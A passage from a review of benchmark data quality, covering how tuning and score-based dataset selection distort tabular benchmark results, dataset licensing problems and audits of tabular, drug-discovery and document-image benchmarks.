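These ties do not make the results wrong. *Beyond IID* reported clear weaknesses in its own authors' models, and its data and code are public, so anyone can rerun the comparison. The TabPFN-3.5 results deserve more caution because a company evaluated its own product and changed part of the procedure. An independent team could settle the question by giving the group column to every model, including the tuned versions.

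### Choosing datasets by their scores

Curators can also distort a suite by using model scores to choose its datasets. TabZilla's selection of 36 "hard" datasets removes tasks on which every model does equally well, but it can favour datasets that look hard only because tuning failed.

Tschalzev and colleagues found that XGBoost and a simple neural network can do about equally well on the dataset colic. But when they used a single validation set, they tended to pick poor settings for the network, which made XGBoost look better. On another dataset, profb, the same problem made the network look better than XGBoost. An experimenter who saw only the final scores would take both gaps for real differences between the models.

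McElfresh and colleagues used their results to examine which properties of a dataset predict whether a neural network or a tree-based model will do better. For each property, they calculated its correlation with the difference in error between the best network and the best tree-based model. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that the property predicts the difference perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship.

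Tschalzev and colleagues repeated this analysis on the 36 hard datasets, first with the published results and then with better-tuned versions of XGBoost and the simple network.

| Property of the dataset | Published, full collection | Published, 36 hard datasets | Retuned, one validation set | Retuned, five validation sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rows (log) | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
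| Rows per feature | 0.55 | 0.73 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| How closely a typical feature tracks the target (log) | −0.41 | −0.90 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Size of the smallest class (log) | −0.35 | −0.85 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Moving from the full collection to the hard datasets strengthened three of the four correlations, even though the models' results were the same. The correlation for the third property went from −0.41 to −0.90. A researcher who looked only at the hard datasets could easily have mistaken the stronger correlation for a general rule about when neural networks work.

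The pattern almost disappeared after retuning. None of the new correlations is larger than 0.22, and with about 36 datasets, chance often produces values of that size. Most of the change came from trying 100 settings instead of at most 30, since the correlations were already close to zero when the retuning used a single validation set.

Tschalzev and colleagues did not retune the models on the full collection, so the weaker correlations there remain untested. BeyondArena's results on large tables still make a link between the number of rows and the winning model plausible, but the retuned results do not support choosing a model by any of the four properties.

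The weak tuning affected later research too. McElfresh and colleagues published all their scores, so other teams did not have to rerun the models. Tschalzev and colleagues name five papers that compared new methods only with those scores. Better tuning alone improved XGBoost's average rank from 5.56 to 1.77, so a new method could beat the published XGBoost scores without outperforming a well-tuned XGBoost.

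Ye and colleagues also used scores to select datasets, but for two purposes. From TALENT's 300 datasets, they chose 45 that clearly favour either tree-based models or neural networks, so that researchers can test whether a change to a network helps where networks are weak. They chose another 45 on which methods rank in much the same order as on the full suite. Researchers can use this second set to estimate a new method's rank on TALENT with less computation, but the set reproduces any imbalance in TALENT's mix of tasks.

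## Missing, wrong and restrictive licences

A licence is the rights holder's statement of what other people may do with a dataset. Even if a dataset is realistic, recent and free of leaks, a curator may have no right to put it in a suite. A missing or wrong licence creates legal risk, but it doesn't change any model's score. Licences affect the science indirectly, by limiting which datasets curators can include, repair and keep available.

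### What a benchmark needs permission to do

A researcher who runs a benchmark downloads each dataset and tests models on it. Curators usually also need to store a copy, so that others can repeat the results if the original site closes. They alter the copy, for instance by deleting a feature that gives away the target, and share the result so that everyone tests on the same data. The licence must permit all these uses, and must permit them for commercial laboratories too if they are to take part.

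Most standard licences for data come from Creative Commons (CC), a non-profit organisation. The letters in a licence's name give its conditions: BY requires credit, SA ("share-alike") requires altered versions to carry the same licence, NC forbids commercial use, and ND ("no derivatives") forbids sharing altered versions. A licence can combine several conditions, as CC BY-NC-ND does.

| Terms | Store a copy and test models | Share a copy | Share an altered version | Commercial use |
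|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain or CC0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CC BY | Yes | With credit | With credit | Yes |
| CC BY-SA | Yes | With credit | With credit, under the same licence | Yes |
| CC BY-NC | Non-commercially | Non-commercially, with credit | Non-commercially, with credit | No |
| CC BY-ND | Yes | With credit | No | Yes |
| Competition rules | Depends on the rules | Usually not | Usually not | Depends on the rules |
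| No licence | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

No-derivatives licences are a particular problem for benchmarks. A curator who finds a leak in a dataset under such a licence can repair a private copy, but can publish only the code that makes the repair, not the repaired table.

According to the US government's page *Open Licenses*, works that federal employees create as part of their jobs are in the US public domain by default, but material from outside parties may need a licence. Owners can also place data in the public domain by giving up their rights with CC0. BIDS's *Appendix II*, part of a standard for organising brain-imaging data, describes CC0 as a worldwide waiver by a holder of copyright or database rights, so someone who holds no rights in a dataset can't waive any by applying CC0 to it.

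### Where the law is unsettled

Experts disagree about whether data with no licence can be reused. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) notes that copyright defaults to "all rights reserved", so reuse may be unlawful unless a legal exception covers it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that a creator who attaches no licence has imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the data as open to commercial use, depending on the country and how much risk they will accept. If copyright does apply, a missing licence does not give permission, so the stricter view is safer for a suite that redistributes data.

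Copyright generally protects creative work rather than bare facts, so a table of flower measurements may have little or no copyright protection in the United States. The European Union has a separate database right, which can protect a substantial investment in collecting data even if nothing in the table is creative. Copying the same table could therefore be lawful in one country and infringing in another.

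Longjohn and colleagues note that it is also unclear whether a model trained on a dataset counts as a derivative work. Reinke and colleagues cite legal studies suggesting that training usually doesn't create a new protected work, but they warn that a no-derivatives clause might still forbid some uses. Benchmarking normally doesn't require publishing the trained models, so this uncertainty matters more to a company that pretrains a model on public tables and releases it. Non-commercial licences raise a different problem for companies, because testing a product on a public benchmark can be both research and marketing.

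A licence doesn't settle every question of permission. Privacy law can still apply, for instance to the personal data in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned documents. BeyondArena dropped the Diabetes dataset on ethical grounds, after widening its criteria to cover cases where the data's creators or the people it describes ask researchers not to use it.

### How licence information goes wrong

Datasets often have no stated licence at their source. Liashkov and colleagues list the terms shown at each download address for the 19 datasets in PaMIR, their benchmark of public loan data. Three addresses show no licence, and two more list it as unknown.

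Someone with no rights in the data can also enter a licence for it. Six of PaMIR's datasets are Kaggle copies whose CC0 label came from a re-uploader rather than the rights holder. BeyondArena reports finding many datasets on OpenML and Kaggle under new names, without proper credit to the source. It suggests that Kaggle's upvotes and medals encourage some users to disguise copies as original contributions. The only reliable way to identify a copy was to find the original source, sometimes by comparing the copy's statistics with those of well-known datasets.

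Contributors also confuse licences for code with licences for data. A GitHub project may contain both code and data but have a single licence file, which its author meant only for the code. Mahari and colleagues think this confusion explains many of the errors they found on hosting sites.

Erickson and colleagues rejected several promising datasets for TabArena because of the default licence for Kaggle competitions. A competition organiser who keeps that licence may unintentionally prevent later benchmarks from using the data.

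Finally, a collection may be released under one licence when its data came under several. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani et al., 2024) gives the example of MineDojo, which combines material about the game Minecraft from YouTube, Reddit and the Minecraft Wiki. The wiki has a CC BY-SA licence, but MineDojo's creators applied new licences to the combined datasets. Sometimes no single licence would work, because two share-alike licences can each require the whole collection to use their own terms.

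### Two Taiwanese datasets from UCI to Kaggle

PaMIR includes a table of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, which I-Cheng Yeh and Che-hui Lien used in a 2009 paper on predicting missed payments. The UCI repository offers the table under CC BY 4.0, which requires attribution. PaMIR downloads a copy from a Kaggle account called "uciml", which labels it CC0, a licence that doesn't require attribution. PaMIR also uses a Kaggle copy of a UCI table of Taiwanese company bankruptcies, but that copy's label is more restrictive than UCI's.

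| Step | Credit-card customers | Company bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| UCI | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY 4.0 |
| Kaggle copy | CC0 | "© authors" |
| PaMIR's instructions to users | Give credit, as UCI's licence requires | Give credit, as UCI's licence requires |

UCI gives both tables the same licence, but someone who checked only Kaggle would conclude that the first has no conditions and that the second cannot be used. Liashkov and colleagues record the Kaggle label but tell users to follow the UCI terms. UCI hosts the data and is not the original owner, so its label is reliable only if the donor had the authority to grant that licence.

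Both tables are also in TabArena, as OpenML datasets 46919 and 46962. TabArena requires the original licence to allow scientific use, which CC BY does. The label on the Kaggle copy of the bankruptcy table could have led a cautious curator to reject a usable dataset.

### Licences on hosting sites compared with the source

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning researchers and lawyers, made the best-known check of licence labels in 2023. It covered 1,858 text datasets from 44 widely used collections for finetuning language models (training them further on examples of good responses). The group left out datasets related to common benchmarks, so its figures describe the hosting sites better than they describe benchmark suites.

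For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence reported on GitHub, Hugging Face, Papers with Code and similar sites. They looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data rather than to the code, and classified it by permitted use. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest. 856 datasets allowed commercial use, and 432 allowed only non-commercial or academic use. The annotators found no licence for the other 570.

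The table compares these results with the labels on three sites. The last two rows add up counts that the audit reports separately.

| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with no licence label | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Label agreed with the audit | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Label was too permissive, as the audit counts it | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Restricted datasets with a label allowing commercial use | 58 of 432 | 122 of 432 | 7 of 432 |
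| Commercially usable datasets with no label | 507 of 856 | 677 of 856 | 520 of 856 |

Mahari and colleagues stress that about two thirds of the Hugging Face labels were in the wrong category. In roughly three quarters of those cases, the label was blank but the annotators had found a licence. The audit also counted blank labels on restricted datasets as too permissive. The most dangerous error, a label allowing commercial use of a dataset whose creators forbid it, affected 28 per cent of the restricted datasets on Hugging Face, 13 per cent on GitHub and 2 per cent on Papers with Code. More often, a careful company would avoid data it could have used.

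OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models, so the audit treated text generated by those models as non-commercial. This choice affects the count of restricted datasets, and it is debatable because the terms are a contract rather than a licence and may not bind someone who obtained the text from a third party.

### Later audits

Later studies have covered far more datasets but usually in less depth. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the licences of 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, along with 140,000 software projects. When a project incorporated a model, it replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5 per cent of cases.

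Even a correct permissive label may not be enough, because common permissive licences also require a copy of the licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, 2026) checked 3,338 datasets and found that 96.5 per cent lacked the required text and only 2.3 per cent had both the text and the notice. A missing file doesn't mean that the owner objects to reuse, but it leaves users without the evidence that should accompany the label.

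These studies can trace a dataset to a model only if the model's developers name the dataset. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), developers declare the training data for just 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face, and nobody knows whether these developers respect licences more or less than others do. The study also relies on labels that uploaders reported, so it can detect a changed label but not one that was wrong from the start.

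In a study by Reinke and colleagues, thirty observers reviewed 249 medical-imaging benchmark competitions from 2018 to 2023. The licence analysis covers 398 of the competitions' 458 tasks. For 20 per cent of the tasks analysed, sources such as the website and the published paper gave conflicting licences, and for 16 per cent the observers could find no licence. Another 8 per cent had a licence for data that was no longer available. Only 40 per cent of the peer-reviewed competitions used the licence that the conference had approved.

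Of the 398 tasks, 80 per cent had some inconsistency, but that figure includes mere inconveniences, such as having to register before downloading restricted data. Reinke and colleagues class 38 per cent as potentially non-compliant, but say that none of their categories is a legal ruling.

Conflicting licences can also be a sign of duplicated data. *DIPBox* (2026) screened more than 74 brain-tumour datasets on Hugging Face and found identical images in datasets with different licences. Training a model on one of these datasets and testing it on another creates train-test overlap. Tracing each dataset to its source would help to reveal both the licence conflicts and the duplicates.

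### Dataset papers at NeurIPS

Benchmark creators don't always state their licence terms clearly, even when they publish at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Wu and colleagues reviewed 238 papers from its datasets and benchmarks track. They included every paper from 2021 and 2022 that introduced a dataset, and 80 of the 193 from 2023. Two reviewers developed categories using 30 papers, then divided up the rest and regularly checked each other's work.

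They found that 136 of the papers, or 57 per cent, built on existing data. It was often unclear how the creators had obtained, filtered or changed the originals, which made it hard to work out which earlier licences still applied.

The location of the terms also varied. They appeared in the appendix or supplementary material of 160 papers and in the main text of 54. Sixteen papers relied on the hosting site for them, and some papers stated them in more than one place. The reviewers found no explicit licence for 36 papers, although their table of licences gives the number as 30.

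CC BY was the most common licence, used by 61 papers, but 72 papers used one of the Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use. Another 24 used the MIT License, which is for software and may not cover all the rights in a dataset.

Some creators handled the problem carefully. One team gave its image dataset no licence because it could not identify all the copyright owners, which was candid but left users without permission. Another team collected only speech recordings whose licences allowed commercial use and released the dataset under CC BY-SA, giving up some material to offer clear terms.

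The review covers what the papers state, not whether their authors had the right to grant the licences. Wu and colleagues expect documentation to be worse elsewhere, because NeurIPS has detailed submission requirements for this track.

### How licences make suites less representative

TabArena accepts a dataset only if its licence allows sharing and use in an academic benchmark. Users must also be able to download it automatically without an account. OpenML was the only repository that met all the curators' technical requirements. Most of the datasets that Erickson and colleagues rejected over licences came from Kaggle and would otherwise have suited the benchmark well. The curators recorded only the first fault they noticed in each dataset, so the total number of datasets with licence problems is unknown.

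These rejections probably make the suite less representative of industrial practice. The TabReD study found that competition data are among the few public sources with the hundreds of engineered features that companies use. A strict licence rule therefore favours simpler tables that researchers can share freely.

The Data Provenance Initiative found a similar pattern in text. Datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use covered 3.4 kinds of task on average, compared with 1.7 for commercially usable ones, and drew on more sources. Such restrictions applied to 61 per cent of the datasets released in 2023, up from an average of 20 per cent in earlier years. Part of the difference comes from counting text generated by OpenAI's models as restricted, and the figures can't be applied to tabular data. They do show that a licensing rule can change what a collection contains as well as its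 size.

Curators also interpret the same terms differently. TabArena includes heloc, a home-equity credit dataset that PaMIR rejected for legal reasons. TabArena also kept Give Me Some Credit, from a 2011 Kaggle competition, so its curators did not exclude every dataset of that kind. PaMIR includes this dataset too, but lists its copy's licence as unknown.

### Sharing instructions instead of data

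A suite can include datasets that its maintainers aren't allowed to redistribute by providing instructions for obtaining and preparing them. PaMIR handles all its data this way, and its catalogue specifies an exact version of each source file. PaMIR's licence covers only the code, so users must follow the original source's terms for the data.

This protects PaMIR's curators more than its users. A user who downloads a Kaggle copy with a doubtful CC0 label still has no assurance that the uploader had the right to apply it. The method also depends on other sites continuing to host the files. Liashkov and colleagues rebuilt all 19 tables on 2 October 2026, but if a host withdraws a file, the software stops with an error and new users cannot get that dataset.

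BeyondArena's curators put more weight on keeping the data available. Their selection criteria include no licence test, and several of the datasets come from sources that don't support redistribution. The curators publish the code that prepares each dataset, as PaMIR does, but they also keep all the processed tables on Hugging Face in one combined backup. *Beyond IID* explains that the backup is there in case Kaggle removes a competition's data, as it once did with the JaneStreet competition.

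The curators say that they do not provide primary hosting or redistribution of the original datasets, but their backup is a public copy. Kaggle requires each user to accept a dataset's terms, which somebody who downloads the backup may never see. Each source's terms determine whether such a copy is allowed, even if it is called a backup. The backup lets researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same tables after the original files are gone.

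## Audits of tabular benchmark suites

An audit checks benchmark data against stated criteria, one dataset at a time. Three teams have carried out large audits of tabular datasets. TabReD (Rubachev et al.) describes the faults in 100 datasets that researchers were already using. TabArena and BeyondArena selected datasets for new suites, so they mostly record their reasons for rejecting the others.

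| | TabReD | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Datasets inspected | 100 | 1,053 | 1,128 |
| Sources | Earlier benchmark papers | 13 earlier benchmark studies | 21 earlier benchmark studies, plus searches of repositories, competition sites and government sites |
| Judges | Not stated (the paper has four authors) | Two curators | Four curators |
| Outcome | Counts of each fault | 51 datasets kept | 142 datasets kept |

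### TabReD's notes on 100 datasets

Rubachev and colleagues took their 100 datasets from TabZilla, the Grinsztajn et al. collection and several other sources. The other sources included TableShift and WildTab, two suites that test models on data unlike their training data, and the ten datasets that accompanied the retrieval model TabR. For each dataset, they published its size and year, a few tags and a short comment.

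One set of tags records how tabular each dataset is, on a scale that Rubachev and colleagues borrowed from Kohli and colleagues. The scale starts with raw data, such as splice, whose columns are successive letters of a DNA sequence. It then moves to tables of similar measurements from one source, such as the word counts in cnae-9, and then to tables of varied measurements from one source. Data from several sources count as semi-tabular or tabular. Other tags mark leaks, synthetic or untraceable data, and datasets that need a temporal split.

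| Suite | Leaks | Synthetic or untraceable | Not inherently tabular | Sound, but may drift over time | Of these, with timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grinsztajn et al. collection (44 datasets) | 7 | 1 | 7 | 22 | 5 |
| TabZilla (36) | 3 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| TableShift (15) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| TabR's datasets (10) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| WildTab (3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All 100 datasets | 11 | 13 | 25 | 53 | 15 |

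The rows don't add up to the totals because some datasets belong to more than one suite and others come from papers that don't have their own row. The electricity dataset, for example, counts as a leak in both TabZilla and the Grinsztajn et al. collection.

The notes list about 40 different datasets with at least one of the three kinds of fault. The separate counts of 11, 13 and 25 add up to 49 because some datasets have more than one fault. The artificial-characters dataset has all three, and several others are both untraceable and not tabular.

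The figure of 25 depends on the cutoff chosen on the scale. The paper describes these datasets as raw data or similar measurements from one source, but only 15 have those tags in the notes. The other datasets evidently include some tables of varied measurements, such as the shape measurements of car silhouettes in the vehicle dataset.

Rubachev and colleagues tagged a dataset for a temporal split if the passage of time could have changed the data during collection. Nearly all the sound datasets met this broad standard, apart from a few such as physics simulations and chemical measurements of wine. The audit did not measure whether the 53 tagged datasets actually drift. The shortage of timestamps is a firmer finding. Without them, nobody could run a temporal split on any of TabZilla's 12 sound datasets that may drift, even to find out whether it would matter.

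The leak count is a minimum. Rubachev and colleagues inspected the taxi, Brazilian housing and medical charges datasets without tagging a leak, but Tschalzev and colleagues later found leaks in all three, which raised the total for the Grinsztajn et al. collection from seven to ten of its 44 datasets. Rubachev and colleagues had noted that only one of the three features in the medical charges data matters for prediction, which is a common sign of a leak. They also suspected leaks in two other datasets, rl and road-safety, because TabR did unusually well on them, but left both out of the count.

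### TabArena's search for usable datasets

Erickson and colleagues started from the dataset lists of 13 benchmark studies. These included the main suites, such as PMLB, OpenML-CC18 and TALENT, and newer collections such as OpenML-CTR23, a set of regression tasks, and TabRepo, a store of precomputed model results. The lists have 1,619 entries in total, of which 1,053 remained after a program removed duplicates by matching names, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

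Two of the authors then went through these datasets by hand. A dataset had to meet ten criteria:

| Criterion | A dataset fails if |
|---|---|
| Unique | It duplicates another dataset, is another version of it, or poses the same task from the same source |
| IID | Its task needs a temporal or grouped split |
| Tabular | It came from images, text, audio or similar data, and the curators could not tell whether tabular models still suit the task |
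| Real | A formula, a random-number program or a simulation produced it |
| Predictive | Nobody published it for prediction or later used it for a real prediction task, or the task is trivial |
| Size | It has fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 training rows |
| Quality | It has a leak that nobody can reverse, harmful preprocessing or too little information about its origin |
| Licence | Its terms forbid sharing or use in an academic benchmark |
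| Access | A program cannot download it without a user account |
| Ethics | The data or the task raises obvious ethical concerns |

The curators could automate only the size checks and part of the search for duplicates. For the other criteria, they often had to find and read the paper that introduced the dataset. When a dataset clearly failed one criterion, they noted the reason and moved on to the next.

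The audit excluded 254 datasets as alternative versions of others. It rejected another 680 for further duplication, small size, non-tabular origins, lack of a predictive purpose, poor quality or unsuitable licences. At least 142 of these were too small, and none failed only because it was too large. Of the remaining 119 datasets, 68 needed a temporal or grouped split and the other 51 entered the suite.

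The paper also reports how many datasets from each earlier collection met the criteria. Its comparison table and appendix give different sizes for some collections. The table below lists both figures, but percentages here use the comparison table, because the appendix doesn't report how many datasets passed.

| Collection | Size in the comparison table | Size in the appendix | Met TabArena's criteria |
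|---|---|---|---|
| TALENT | 300 | 300 | 39 |
| TabRepo | 200 | 279 | 19 |
| Kohli and colleagues | 187 | Not listed | 17 |
| AutoML Benchmark | 104 | 104 | 15 |
| TabZilla (full collection) | 196 | 176 | 13 |
| Grinsztajn et al. collection | 47 | 45 | 12 |
| OpenML-CC18 | 72 | 72 | 9 |
| OpenML-CTR23 | 35 | 35 | 8 |
| TabReD | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| PMLB | Not listed | 450 | Not given |

The comparison table also covers four collections from papers about particular models or methods. One contributed 10 of its 118 datasets, and the other three contributed one each. The passes across all the collections add up to 145 but include only 51 distinct datasets, each of which appears in nearly three collections on average.

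### What the exclusion counts mean

Because the curators stopped at the first clear fault, TabArena's counts are not rates of each defect. Suppose a share a of datasets came from images and a share b have leaks, and that the two faults are independent. Curators who always check for images first will record leaks in a share of only:

b(1 − a)

For TabArena, Erickson and colleagues recorded only the first fault they noticed in each dataset, so readers can't correct the fault counts. Suppose that, of 100 datasets, 40 came from images, 30 have leaks, and 12 of these have both faults. Curators who check for images first will record 40 image datasets and only 18 leaks, while curators who check for leaks first will record 30 leaks and only 28 image datasets. The artificial-characters dataset has three faults in the TabReD notes but could add only one to TabArena's totals.

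The count of non-IID tasks is easier to interpret because it covers only datasets that had passed every other test. Of those 119 datasets, 57 per cent needed a temporal or grouped split. The percentage may differ for the 934 datasets that had failed for other reasons, because many of those were textbook formulas, for which a random split is suitable.

A dataset can also be excluded from a suite because it is out of scope. TabArena admits only IID tasks, so none of the eight TabReD datasets qualified, because all have temporal splits. Four also came from Kaggle competitions, so the licence rule might have excluded some of them anyway. BeyondArena later accepted all eight. A tiny medical table may likewise be sound and useful, but TabArena's procedure was not designed to evaluate models on so few rows.

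For the same reason, a suite's pass rate is a poor guide to the quality of the datasets that failed. The Grinsztajn et al. collection has one of the highest pass rates, at 12 of 47, or 26 per cent, yet it also has ten known leaks. Its curators had already excluded small tables and time series, which often fail TabArena's test. TabZilla's full collection has a pass rate of 7 per cent, partly because it includes many small datasets.

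A dataset that passed may still be flawed in the older suite, because Erickson and colleagues matched datasets by name, then looked for the original version and used that. For example, the bank-marketing table that Rubachev and colleagues inspected has 10,578 rows and seven features, while TabArena's has 45,211 rows and 13 features. Anyone using one of the 51 datasets should therefore take it from TabArena rather than from an older suite.

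### BeyondArena's wider criteria

*Beyond IID* describes the curation of BeyondArena, which began with 304 datasets from the collections behind TabArena. TabArena had accepted some of these and rejected others as non-IID, too small or otherwise faulty. The curators added datasets from seven benchmarks that specialise in text, changes over time or other difficult data. They also searched public sites for popular datasets and for subjects that the existing suites covered poorly.

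They kept 142 of 1,128 datasets, or 12.6 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for TabArena. That doesn't mean they found better data. They had left out many obvious duplicates before they started counting, and their criteria admitted more kinds of task:

| Question | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|
| Which splits may a task need? | Random only | Random, temporal or grouped |
| How many training rows? | 500 to 250,000 | At least 100, with very large tables cut to 1 million |
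| May the data come from images, text or audio? | Only with evidence that tabular models still suit the task | Yes, if recent papers show that tabular models remain competitive |
| Are simulated data realistic? | No | Sometimes, but the curators leave them to specialist benchmarks |
| When is a task trivial? | One model is always perfect, or several tie for the best score | All untuned models get the same better-than-random score |
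| Is there a licence test? | Yes | No |

Most of the rejected datasets were duplicates, did not represent a real application or had never been meant for prediction.

The new criteria are stricter in some respects, as they exclude tasks from neighbouring fields that have their own benchmarks, such as predicting clicks on advertisements, recommending products and forecasting time series. The difference between forecasting and a temporal tabular task is subtle, and depends on what information is available for each prediction. A shop that forecasts its sales on 1 March for every day of the month has only the information available on 1 March. A delivery company might also train a model on 1 March, but when it estimates an arrival time on 20 March, it knows the traffic on that day. *Beyond IID* classes only the delivery company's task as temporal tabular data. If a benchmark treated the shop's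 task in the same way, it would give the model information that the shop wouldn't have.

The final collection has 103 IID, 21 temporal and 18 grouped datasets. It includes 49 of TabArena's 51 datasets, and 20 more that would have met TabArena's limits on size and task type. A further 34 are IID but too small or too large for TabArena. Most of the added datasets therefore fall outside TabArena's scope.

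At least one of the four curators reviewed each selected dataset, and two or more reviewed 51 per cent of them, so about 70 datasets were included after only one curator's review. The team discussed disputed cases. *Beyond IID* does not report what share of the 986 rejected datasets had more than one reviewer.

After rechecking TabArena's datasets, the curators dropped the diabetes data on ethical grounds and anneal because every model classified it perfectly. A year earlier, Erickson and colleagues had written that none of their remaining candidates was trivial. They had also corrected for many faults in older suites, so this oversight suggests that even careful curation needs repeating.

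Lennart Purucker and Andrej Tschalzev led the curation of TabArena and also worked on the curation of BeyondArena, so the two suites are not independent checks on each other. A misjudgement about what counts as a realistic task could easily have carried over from one to the other. Rubachev and colleagues worked separately, so comparisons with their notes are more informative.

### Attempts to automate the work

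Inspecting a thousand datasets by hand is slow, so BeyondArena tried using AI agents. It found that they couldn't apply most of its curation criteria faithfully, and attributes this more to missing information than to poor tools. For instance, to decide whether a random split is suitable, an agent needs to know who would use the predictions and when, which repository pages rarely explain. Language models asked to infer such details made some up and misjudged others.

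The agents were more useful for paperwork. Once a person had made the decisions, the curators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to enter them into a standard template, and they have published the instructions they gave it. They expect automation to improve as more datasets get reliable descriptions in a standard format, since agents could then apply written rules to recorded facts.

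*Beyond IID* gives no error rates for the agents and doesn't compare different models, so it cannot show how far the agents fell short of the human curators. The curators also sometimes failed to trace a dataset after a long search, and then had to decide for themselves whether to trust it. A more capable agent might find an obscure paper that a person had missed, but it could not recover facts that nobody wrote down.

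TabReD's counts offer some support for manual selection. TabZilla and the Grinsztajn et al. collection, which their curators filtered partly by automatic rules, account for most of the faults in its comparison of suites, while TableShift has no leaks, untraceable data or non-tabular data. But TableShift has only 15 datasets, many of them from large, well-documented government surveys and hospital databases. Those sources may explain its lack of these faults as much as the way its creators chose the datasets.

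### Where the audits disagree

All three teams published notes on individual datasets, which makes it possible to compare their judgements:

| Dataset | TabReD notes | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| splice | Raw data, not tabular | Accepted | Accepted |
| Bioresponse | Similar measurements from one source, not tabular | Accepted | Accepted |
| credit-g | Needs a temporal split, but has no dates | Accepted as IID | Accepted as IID |
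| Miami housing | Needs a temporal split, and has dates | Accepted as IID | Accepted as IID |
| Homesite insurance | Temporal split | Not in the suite | Accepted as IID |
| Mercedes-Benz testing times | No temporal split needed | Not in the suite | Accepted as temporal |

Some of these disagreements are about how specialists work today. The Bioresponse dataset describes molecules by 1,776 numerical features. Rubachev and colleagues object that methods using a molecule's structure do better than methods using such features. TabArena and BeyondArena both require tabular models to be a reasonable choice for the task, and both accept the dataset. A chemist could help settle the question, but none of the audits reports consulting outside specialists on it.

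The disagreements about time arise partly because Rubachev and colleagues asked whether the data could have changed during collection, while BeyondArena asked which split best matches the original application. House prices in Miami may well have changed during 2016, but a random split could still suit someone who wants to estimate the value of other homes sold that year.

That defence is weaker for credit-g, because a bank scores new applicants rather than old ones. A lender would want a temporal split, by the same reasoning that *Beyond IID* applies to fraud prevention. But the table has no dates, so a curator must either accept a random split or leave the dataset out. Diamonds, bank-marketing and Give Me Some Credit raise the same difficulty. These datasets may therefore be labelled IID partly because their data do not support a temporal split, even if a user would need one.

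The Homesite data are a clearer case because both teams had the dates. The task is to predict whether a customer who receives an insurance quote will buy the policy. Rubachev and colleagues chose the dataset for TabReD because it allowed a temporal split, while BeyondArena splits it randomly. An insurer would presumably use the model on future customers, which favours the temporal split.

Published notes also let readers catch plain mistakes. The TabReD notes list 10,000 rows for credit-g, which has 1,000, and 155 rows for qsar-biodeg, which has 1,054 in TabArena's version. Neither error affects the audit's main counts, but readers couldn't tell that from the counts alone. Erickson and colleagues invite people to challenge their decisions. BeyondArena supplies a notebook for each dataset with the code and the curators' comments, so a critic can change one decision and rerun the preparation.

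The notes don't show how often two curators would independently reach the same verdict, and none of the teams reports a measure of agreement. Two people could test this by judging the same random sample of datasets without seeing each other's notes. They would need to check every criterion for each dataset, which would also give the defect rates that can't be calculated from TabArena's counts.

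## Audits of drug-discovery and document-image benchmarks

Most checks in the tabular audits required a person to read about each dataset. In drug discovery, a program can do more of the checking because it can test whether two rows describe the same molecule.

A typical molecular benchmark lists molecules as text strings, each with a measured property, such as how quickly liver cells break the molecule down. In SMILES, the usual notation, ethanol can be written as CCO or OCC, so curators have to convert all strings to one standard form before they look for duplicates.

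Chemists want models that work on molecules unlike those already tested, so a random split is often too easy. Many benchmarks use a scaffold split, which groups molecules by their core ring structure and puts each whole group in either the training or the test set. Tanimoto similarity, a common measure of how new a test molecule is, divides the number of small substructures two molecules share by the number found in at least one of them. If one molecule has 40 substructures, another has 50 and they share 30, their similarity is 30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5.

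### Overlap, label conflicts and activity cliffs

*Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies* (Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber, 2026) checked 51 configurations, each a dataset with a particular split. The table's last column gives the average similarity between each test molecule and its closest match in the training or validation data.

| Collection | Configurations | What the models predict | Similarity to closest match |
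|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 7 | How the body absorbs and processes a drug | 0.494 |
| Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC) | 22 | The same, plus some physical properties | 0.559 |
| MoleculeNet | 9 | Toxicity, solubility and other properties | 0.589 |
| Drug-target sets | 13 | Whether, or how strongly, a drug binds to a protein | 0.779 |

Schuh and colleagues first cleaned the strings that represent molecules, for example by removing salts and writing alternative forms of a molecule the same way. They counted an overlap when the same cleaned string appeared in the test set and in the training or validation set. They counted a label conflict when one molecule had two different labels. Numerical labels had to differ by at least three standard deviations of the training labels, so only large disagreements counted.

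An activity cliff is a pair of different molecules with a similarity of at least 0.9 whose labels differ by the same standard. Cliffs may be a sign that a dataset mixes measurements from different laboratories, but they can also be real, because a small change to a molecule sometimes destroys its effect. Medicinal chemists learn a lot from such cases.

Schuh and colleagues report the highest overlap rate, 4.95 per cent, in TDC's Clearance_Hepatocyte_AZ, a dataset on how liver cells break down drugs. Severe label conflicts peaked at 0.74 per cent in MoleculeNet's ClinTox, and cliffs at 0.175 per cent in its BACE dataset. These rates are percentages of the whole dataset, so the affected share of the test set may be higher. Polaris had overlap in only one dataset and no label conflicts.

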